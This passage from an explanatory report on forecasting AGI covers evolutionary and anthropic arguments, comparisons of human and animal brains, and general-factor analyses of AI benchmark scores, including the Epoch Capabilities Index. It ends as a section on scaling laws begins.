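However, engineers could take shortcuts, because much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With those figures, the same calculation gives a wait of anywhere from zero to more than 150 years. Other forecasters have tried to estimate when AGI will arrive from the computation that a single brain performs. This avoids simulating evolution but needs its own assumptions to link that computation to AGI.

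### The bias in learning from our own planet

Chalmers's argument also assumes that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Suppose it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would still see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere, because planets where it failed to evolve have no observers. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*.

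Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to explain the disagreement. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, you had a 1% chance. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are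 even after you look.

The choice between the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions greatly affects the evolutionary argument. Under self-indication, a universe full of intelligent life is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as one where it is vanishingly rare, if both seemed equally likely at first. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from so little observation. Under self-sampling, the bare fact that humans evolved is not evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. A forecaster who takes that view needs evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

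Abilities that evolved more than once are evidence of this kind. An observer's own ancestors must have evolved whatever intelligence requires, but other species need not have. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are clever too. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

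So the step from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain was probably not a fluke. Shulman notes in a set of slides that human intelligence could still have been a fluke in two ways. The step from crow or chimpanzee to human may have been very hard, or the wormlike ancestor may already have had an unusually extensible nervous system. Animal comparisons can't rule out the second possibility, because nervous systems have a single ancient origin.

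The time intelligence took to appear on Earth also suggests that it doesn't evolve easily. It took over four billion years, and the physicist Brandon Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for about ten billion years in all. He argued that it would be a coincidence if the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence were close to the time a planet stays habitable. If the typical time were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared earlier. It is therefore probably much longer, and most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. Later estimates give Earth only about another billion habitable years, which means intelligence appeared even closer to the end of the habitable period than Carter assumed.

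The same reasoning limits how many very unlikely steps could have led to intelligence. If intelligence needed *n* steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's lifetime, the chance of completing them all by a given time rises with the *n*th power of that time. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven such steps, only 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early. With a hundred steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one such step probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

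This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard any one of them was. A single step could have needed a trillion years on average, and the survivors' history would look the same. If that step was the origin of the nerve cell, it may not be an obstacle to AI, because engineers can already simulate neurons reasonably well. But if the step was whatever separates people from chimpanzees, it may be what AI researchers have to find.

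### How wide is the human range?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people wrongly picture the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as similar to the large gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises his argument that the gap between the mouse and the chimpanzee is immense, and the gap between the two humans trivial, when measured by neurons, brain structure or evolutionary effort. Nick Bostrom drew a scale similar to Yudkowsky's in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

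The forecast is that machines will spend a long time below human level and then pass the whole human range quickly. Suppose machines take 60 years to get from the level of a mouse to that of the least able person, and the human range is a twentieth as wide as that gap. At a steady pace, they would cross the human range in three years. *The range of human intelligence*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes the inference in much this way.

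The same group, AI Impacts, has measured how long machines took to cross the range of human performance in particular tasks. It gives times for chess and for StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game. It also gives times for draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

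| Task | Range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

In draughts, programs reached beginner level about five years after the first attempt and took another 38 to beat everyone, so they spent most of that time within the human range. Only image recognition looks as Yudkowsky's scale would suggest. Programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person's accuracy and three more to match a trained person's. But the range from an untrained to a trained person is also narrower than the range from a beginner to a world champion.

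The dates are approximate. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments, so Grace relies on informed guesses that they had passed human beginners by 1987. Her end date is 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match that May. Three games are weak evidence, but a version released that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win just over 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. This assumes that odds multiply, as they do in standard rating systems, so that 89/11 × 11/89 gives even odds. Even if either date is off by a few years, the interval is still much longer than three years.

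AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues that AI developers could take a long time to cross the range of human intelligence, even though human brains are very similar. A car with a blocked fuel line is almost identical to one that works, but it doesn't run. That small physical difference doesn't show how long the first carmakers needed to get from a vehicle that barely moved to one that ran well.

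The result also depends on what one measures. A reader of Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed the scale, commented that even a mouse and Einstein are close together in the space of possible brain designs, since both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. On that measure, a machine at mouse level would already be close to Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky was talking about general intelligence, which draughts programs never had, so a defender of the scale can fairly set them aside. But a scale of general intelligence is harder to use. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil places narrow AI below humans even where it outperforms them, because it can do only a few things. A system's position on the scale therefore depends on both how well it does each task and how many tasks it can do. If a system is better than every human at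 some tasks and worse than a child at others, there is no single date on which it enters the human range.

The game results are a reason not to assume that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly, but they don't rule it out, because the time it takes depends on the pace of progress as well as the width of the range. Thirty years of work on Go by small teams with slow computers might correspond to three years at ten times the pace. A forecaster needs technical models to estimate that pace and can't get it by comparing mice with physicists.

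### Brain size and social learning

Another common argument is based on brain size. People are cleverer than other primates and have more neurons. If the extra neurons explain the extra cleverness, then making artificial neural networks larger should eventually make them as capable as people, without any new ideas.

The strongest biological evidence for this comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely and then counts the nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. That is about what they expected for a primate brain of that size, which suggests that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger. Rodent brains add far fewer neurons for each gram they grow, and her team estimated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as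 a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms.

The elephant is a problem for comparisons based on total neuron count. Herculano-Houzel's team counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which is more closely associated with reasoning, had 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a human. Gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 9 billion cortical neurons, and chimpanzees about 6 billion.

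Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead again, but this measure is less convincing as an explanation if it was chosen after seeing that it favours humans. Humans may not lead on it anyway, because another team, using a different counting method, estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex.

It isn't clear what to count in a machine when comparing it with a brain. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reports an interview in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared large language models with a cat. He said a cat has 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had about as many parameters. Since a cat still understood the physical world far better, he concluded that researchers were missing something big. Language Log replies that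 a connection between living neurons is much more complicated than one parameter, so the two numbers may not be comparable. Neither the cat's better understanding nor the similar totals establish how large a network needs to be.

Social learning offers a different explanation of human success. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests measured skills for dealing with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others measured social skills, such as copying a solution or working out what another person wanted.

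| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Children of that age already have nearly all the cortical neurons they will ever have, well over twice as many as a chimpanzee. If more neurons alone brought a general advantage, the children should have done better than the chimpanzees on the physical tests as well. The orangutans' performance also fits this theory poorly, because they probably have more cortical neurons than the chimpanzees but did worse. The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which later allow them to acquire everything else.

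Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. Humans ran the tests, so only the children were reading the behaviour of their own species. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected to this at the time. The children were also very young, whereas many of the apes were fully grown. An adult human would have beaten every chimpanzee on the physical tests, and the study can't show how much of that later advantage comes from teaching and how much from a brain that is still maturing. The two explanations are also compatible, since learning from others may itself need a large cortex.

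The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that much of what humans can do comes from culture. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts one of Henrich's examples in *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher. Nobody dropped into the Arctic could work out from scratch how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal. People learn how by copying their elders, and small improvements accumulate over generations.

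If Henrich is right, the date when networks match the brain in size should matter less to a forecaster, because a system trained on human text starts with much of what human culture has accumulated. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), cites the AI researcher Quintin Pope's argument that humans had modern brains some 60,000 years ago but took another 50,000 years to reach agriculture because they first had to build up a culture. AI systems acquire that culture in training, so Pope doesn't expect them to repeat the sudden human take-off.

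Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, agreed only in part. He told Patel that language models had inherited a culture but did not yet add to one, for instance by writing books for other models to learn from. He thought they still lacked part of what made humans successful, and that a larger network alone would not supply it.

### Do animal abilities have to come first?

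Evolution produced animals that could see, move and hunt long before it produced any that could do algebra. Some researchers expect machines to follow the same order. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers "almost all the way" to understanding human intelligence, and he called language a thin veneer. LeCun wrote in 2023 that researchers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI, and that they were nowhere near either.

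Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal has goals, learns what happens when it acts, and can find out that it was wrong. Patel objected that children imitate adults and that schools teach by example. Sutton replied that infants mostly try things and watch the results, that school comes late, and that squirrels learn without it. He accepted Henrich's account of seal hunting but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

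The resulting forecast is that language models will not lead to human-level AI, however much companies spend on them. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun dismissed the industry's bet on them as "complete BS". Sutton has since given language models a good deal more credit than the word "veneer" suggests, putting their contribution at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

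Machines have been acquiring abilities in nearly the opposite order, which is a problem for this view. Moravec described the pattern, now known as *Moravec's paradox*, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move effortlessly and don't notice how complicated these abilities are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. It feels hard because humans are not very good at it yet, and engineers have much less evolved machinery to match. A forecaster's rule of thumb would be that the older an ability is, the later machines will acquire it.

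Much of the record up to 2026 fits this pattern. Programs became superhuman at draughts in 1994 and at Go in 2017. By 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Yet in a 2026 talk, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun pointed to the continued absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere without human help.

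Driving shows how long physical tasks can take to automate. Karpathy told Patel that a truck drove itself in a demonstration in 1986, and that he had a faultless ride in a self-driving car in about 2014. In 2025 he still considered the problem unfinished. He said each improvement in reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, had taken about as much work as the one before.

Image recognition is an exception to Moravec's paradox. Sight is ancient, so machines should have acquired it late, but on AI Impacts' dates they matched a trained person at labelling photographs by about 2015, two years before they mastered Go. Labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing, so this exception counts less against the paradox than it first appears to. People may also find the paradox convincing because they remember the examples that fit it. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or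 hard for both, don't seem paradoxical, so people don't collect them as examples.

Sutton and LeCun can accept the whole record and still be right. They can say that success at chess or mathematics was never the important part of intelligence, and that full human-level AI won't arrive until AI has animal-level competence. Whether that would delay AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition requires a robot to assemble a model car, as the harder Metaculus question does, the forecast date should be later. The argument matters much less for a forecast about work that people do at a keyboard, unless that work also turns out to need the kind of learning that squirrels do.

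### Animals and "ghosts"

Karpathy questions whether the comparison with animals applies to current systems. A newborn zebra is on its feet and following its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. AI developers train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet, a very different process from evolution, and Karpathy says the result is less like an animal than like "ghosts or spirits". He calls this training a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that provides a starting point for further learning.

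Patel pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must supply mainly a way of learning, whereas training on text supplies a lot of knowledge. Karpathy answered that training supplies both, and that the knowledge may be a handicap because models rely on what they have memorised when they meet something new. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving ability. He also thinks developers should make their systems somewhat more like animals over time.

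If Karpathy is right, which tasks are easy for machines depends on how people train them, and how long ago an ability evolved matters only indirectly. Abilities should arrive early where there are many records of people using them, or where a machine can practise easily and score itself, as it can in Go. This account and Moravec's would explain equally well why machines could write essays before they could do housework. Karpathy's account also fits the early success with photographs, which are abundant on the internet.

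The two accounts lead to different predictions about skills that are recent in evolution but rarely written down, such as calming an angry client or knowing which colleague to ask for help. Moravec's rule implies that machines should acquire the reasoning behind such skills fairly early. If records and practice matter most, machines should acquire it late, and a forecast for office work should allow extra time for them to learn what experienced staff know but have never written down.

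## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together, as human abilities do?

Because of the positive manifold, someone who knows that a person is good at mathematics can reasonably guess that they are above average at languages too. People rely on guesses like this when they call someone "smarter". If one dimension also describes most of the differences between AI systems, the word makes sense for machines too, and a forecaster can project a single quantity and draw conclusions about many tasks from it. If several dimensions are needed, success in one field is weak evidence about the others, and each field needs its own forecast. The workers in the trivia experiment expected an AI system's abilities to be closely linked, but the experiment couldn't show whether they were right.

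Abilities can rise and fall together without being equally strong. Suppose three AI models score 20%, 30% and 40% on a drawing test and 60%, 70% and 80% on a law test. The correlation is perfect, because the drawing scores rise in step with the law scores, yet all three models are far worse at drawing than at law. A correlation describes differences between systems, so it doesn't show how even any one system's abilities are.

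### Extracting a general factor from a table of scores

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more. *Principal component analysis* then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model:

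G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

The z's are one model's rescaled scores on the K benchmarks, and the w's are the weights, whose squares must add up to 1. This sum is the first component. When the weights are all positive and similar in size, it is close to a plain average, and researchers interpret it as general ability. The second component is the weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

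If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

The first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores on four benchmarks that all correlate with one another at 0.9, and still explains 25% if the four are uncorrelated. A high share is easier to reach with few benchmarks. When every correlation is 0.3, the share is 48% with four benchmarks and 32% with forty.

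Some researchers use factor analysis instead, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each.

### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. The sample came from 3,862 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after near-duplicates were removed. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

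Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicted its rank in coding almost as well as it predicted its rank on another mathematics test.

Later studies used other models and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included professional work and multi-step use of software tools. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered six areas of creativity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for major models released since 2019. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores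 = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed newer benchmarks and estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

| Source | AI models | Benchmarks or areas | Variation on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

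So AI abilities do rise and fall together, and on these figures they do so more closely than human abilities. Epoch's data also showed a small second dimension, only just distinguishable from noise. Models high on it were good at tasks that require a series of actions, such as operating a computer, but poor at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. Epoch named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were from OpenAI.

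Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. He split the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | AI models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
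| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers all used the same method until early 2024, training ever larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise. For example, some built models that reason at length before answering.

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. With four models, three components always account for all the variation, so the first accounts for at least a third even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't test this period statistically, and in the larger samples no second component passed his test. By then, leading models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When scores are bunched near the maximum, small chance differences determine the ranking and correlations fall, regardless of how the underlying abilities have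 changed.

His comparison of the two middle periods on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, gives somewhat stronger evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. But Zhu's newer and harder benchmarks still correlated at 0.79 on average in July 2026, so any split in late 2024 had not grown into a general separation of abilities. That figure probably overstates the general factor slightly, since the leaderboard mixes models of different ages.

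### How the capability index works

Few models have taken the same benchmarks, because developers stop using old ones as models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It uses a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

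C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

An example with a slope of 0.1 for every benchmark shows how this links models that never took the same test. Model A scores 73% on an old benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on a new one, which puts it 10 points below. The new benchmark is therefore 20 points harder. Model B takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so it is 10 points more capable than A and should score about 88% on the old benchmark. The real calculation has hundreds of such links that are never perfectly consistent, so it finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

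The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. A model's value can shift slightly when new results are added, because every benchmark score affects the whole calculation.

The formula gives each AI model a single number for capability, so the index assumes a general factor and can't be used as evidence for one. The evidence is how well that assumption fits the data, and Epoch reports that the scores predicted from the index closely match the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* nevertheless accepts that one number can't fully describe a model, since one model may lead in coding and another in understanding images.

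To test how much a single general factor leaves out, Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven, once with that factor alone and once with three factors. Using three factors reduced the average squared error on the professional and tool-use benchmarks by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The gain was real but small, and it disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods.

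### Adding people to the scale

The index's formula gives whoever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark. This works tolerably well for comparing AI models with each other, but it fails when people are included, because a single scale can't place people both far below and far above the same models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best AI models score about 95%. On a visual test called VPCT, three volunteers got almost everything right, while many AI models that excel at science did badly.

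In September 2026 researchers published an extension of the index with four skills in place of one. They entered nine groups of people as test-takers, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The expected score became

c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where c is the score from guessing, S is the same S-shaped curve as before, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The θ's are the test-taker's four skills, and the a's are how much the benchmark draws on each. A strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers named each skill after the benchmarks that mostly measure it. In six of their ten runs, the comparison in late August 2026 looked like this:

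| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, difficult mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the tests |

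Whether AI had passed "human level" therefore depended on which skill was tested and which people it was compared with. AI's lead in science is also less impressive than it sounds, because these benchmarks reward broad recall. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored only 43%.

The ranking depends heavily on assumptions, because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills. The researchers therefore required experts to be rated at least as high as generalists on every skill, and committees at least as high as their members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models would probably improve on the last, and by more if more time had passed, although the scores could outweigh this assumption. With both assumptions, all ten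 runs produced the same four skills.

Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best AI models ranked lower than average adults on fluid intelligence but were close to passing every human group on agentic capabilities. Both placements fitted the scores equally well, so the data can't show which is right. Better measurements of people would help. On one mathematics benchmark, for example, the skilled generalist group consists of one computer science student who isn't fond of mathematics, and the expert group consists of one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

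People and machines with similar scores may fail for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models a test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must not reopen boxes known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their past moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The AI models always had the full record of moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder version when the boxes were shown as images. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of what the images already showed.

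In the same paper, the general factor barely predicted models' scores on a visual version of Raven's matrices. These scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models, the true value could be a good deal higher. Because Raven's matrices are a standard measure of general reasoning in people, a forecaster who relied on human experience would have expected a strong correlation.

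### Why do the scores rise together?

Part of the correlation arises because later models are better at nearly everything. If a researcher tested children aged 4 to 16 on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, all three results would correlate strongly because older children do better at each. Epoch warns that its figures have this problem. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

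In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on the school mathematics benchmark and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If nothing else connected the two, their correlation would be √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. After he removed the trend over time, the remaining differences in scores on those benchmarks still correlated at 0.47, the weakest correlation among the ten pairs. The first component's share of the variation across the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment reduced the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from about 75% to 60%. So release date explains a good part of the general factor but not most of it. Removing the trend also removes real progress, as Zhu points out, so the adjusted figures may understate how closely abilities are linked.

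Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the average correlation between 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters. He suspected that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation, was mostly a proxy for size. When he included size and corrected for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, two factors of similar strength replaced it. But the correction alone, without size, produced much the same split. The number of abilities a study finds therefore depends partly on its statistical method.

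Shared training data are another possible cause. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, so two models may be good at both history and chemistry because both learned from many of the same pages. Many models are also derived from others. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and noted that many are modified versions or blends of a few original models. Counting each as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by removing near-duplicates, but they could not remove the effect of shared training text.

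AI systems' scores could also rise together because developers choose to improve many abilities at once, even if the abilities are not linked. Customers want one model that can write, code and do mathematics, so companies work on all three. Epoch calls this possibility a "contingent" world, in which each ability takes separate work and developers pay for all of it. It contrasts this with a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability controls performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything.

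Claudiness is mild evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Companies also spend money on specialised training material for particular industries, which suggests they don't expect general improvement to be enough. On the other side, early language models learned only to predict the next word, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. Some abilities probably spread widely while others need separate work. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't prepared them for, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

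### A summary or a cause?

A general factor can be an accurate summary even when no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. His argument also works for three imaginary AI benchmarks that draw on three completely unrelated skills:

- Benchmark 1 needs reading and arithmetic.
- Benchmark 2 needs reading and coding.
- Benchmark 3 needs arithmetic and coding.

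Any two benchmarks share one of their two skills, so their scores correlate at 0.5 if each skill counts equally. By the earlier formula, the first component accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 3, or 67%, of the variation. Ilić and Gignac found almost exactly the same percentage in 591 real models. Their result may still reflect a real common ability, but the percentage alone can't establish that.

If a single ability causes all three scores, improving it will raise them all. If the benchmarks merely overlap, better reading will raise the first two scores, and therefore the average, but leave the third unchanged.

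To look for causes, Krakauer removed the general factor and examined what was left. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated positively, as did school mathematics and programming, while most pairs across those groups correlated negatively. He concluded that models gain one kind of ability partly at the expense of another. The negative correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because subtracting a nearly equal-weighted general score forces each model's remaining scores to add up to almost zero, so if one is high, others must be low. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The groupings may well be real, but the overall negative pattern would appear even without a trade-off.

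Hardy and colleagues found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores on their leaderboard well. Larger models had more general ability than smaller ones, but sometimes did better on one benchmark and worse on another. So even with a strong general factor, the next model may not improve at everything.

### What a rise in the index supports

If a new model scores higher on the index, a forecaster can reasonably expect it to do better on most benchmarks like those already included, but how much better depends on the benchmark. Epoch's index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks behind it, with values ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Knowing a model's place on the index reduces the uncertainty about its benchmark score, measured as a standard deviation, by a little over half at a correlation of 0.90 but only about a tenth at 0.46. Both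 reductions are somewhat overstated because each benchmark helped determine the index.

One model's small lead over another released in the same month is weaker evidence of greater general ability than a large gain over several years, because differences in specialisation matter more when general ability is similar. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which would raise a model's index score by more than its usefulness. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which are a better starting point for forecasts about those fields.

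The index can't reveal a weakness that every AI model shares. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, points out that factor studies can only find abilities on which models differ. If no model can learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, for instance, the general factor will look just as strong as if they all could. The team instead rates tasks by how much they demand of 18 abilities chosen in advance, and measures how each model's performance changes as each demand rises. Given one task a model would pass and one it would fail, the method ranked them correctly 73% to 85% of the time for 15 models on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 50% for guessing. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the method can miss abilities that aren't on the list, but it lets a forecaster compare a model with a particular job.

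For forecasts of AGI, the distinction between deep and contingent progress matters more than the size of the general factor. If progress is deep, a rising index is evidence that AI is also improving at jobs nobody has built a benchmark for. If it is contingent, the index will keep rising as long as companies can afford to work on every benchmark, but AI will improve more slowly at jobs they haven't planned for. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could run a hospital ward should therefore check both how fast the index is rising and whether developers are training AI for that work.

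## What do scaling laws and capability trends predict, and what do they leave to judgement?

A rising capability index shows that AI is improving, but not when AGI will arrive. To estimate a date, forecasters start with something they can project, such as how much training computation companies will buy, and reason from it to AGI in up to four steps.

| Step | What researchers measure | What forecasters assume |
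|---|---|---|
| From computation to prediction error | The errors of hundreds of trained models | Much larger models will follow the same equation |
| From prediction error to benchmark scores | The scores of models with different errors | Scores will keep following the same curve |
| From benchmark scores to useful work | How long people take on test tasks, and how often AI succeeds | Real work is like the test tasks |
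| From useful work to AGI | Almost nothing | A particular level of performance is enough |

Some forecasts skip the early steps. A forecaster who extends a line through past time horizons, for instance, doesn't need a scaling law.

### From computation to prediction error

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. They measure its error as a *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this scaling law:

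L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word of a text is not always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training text grow.

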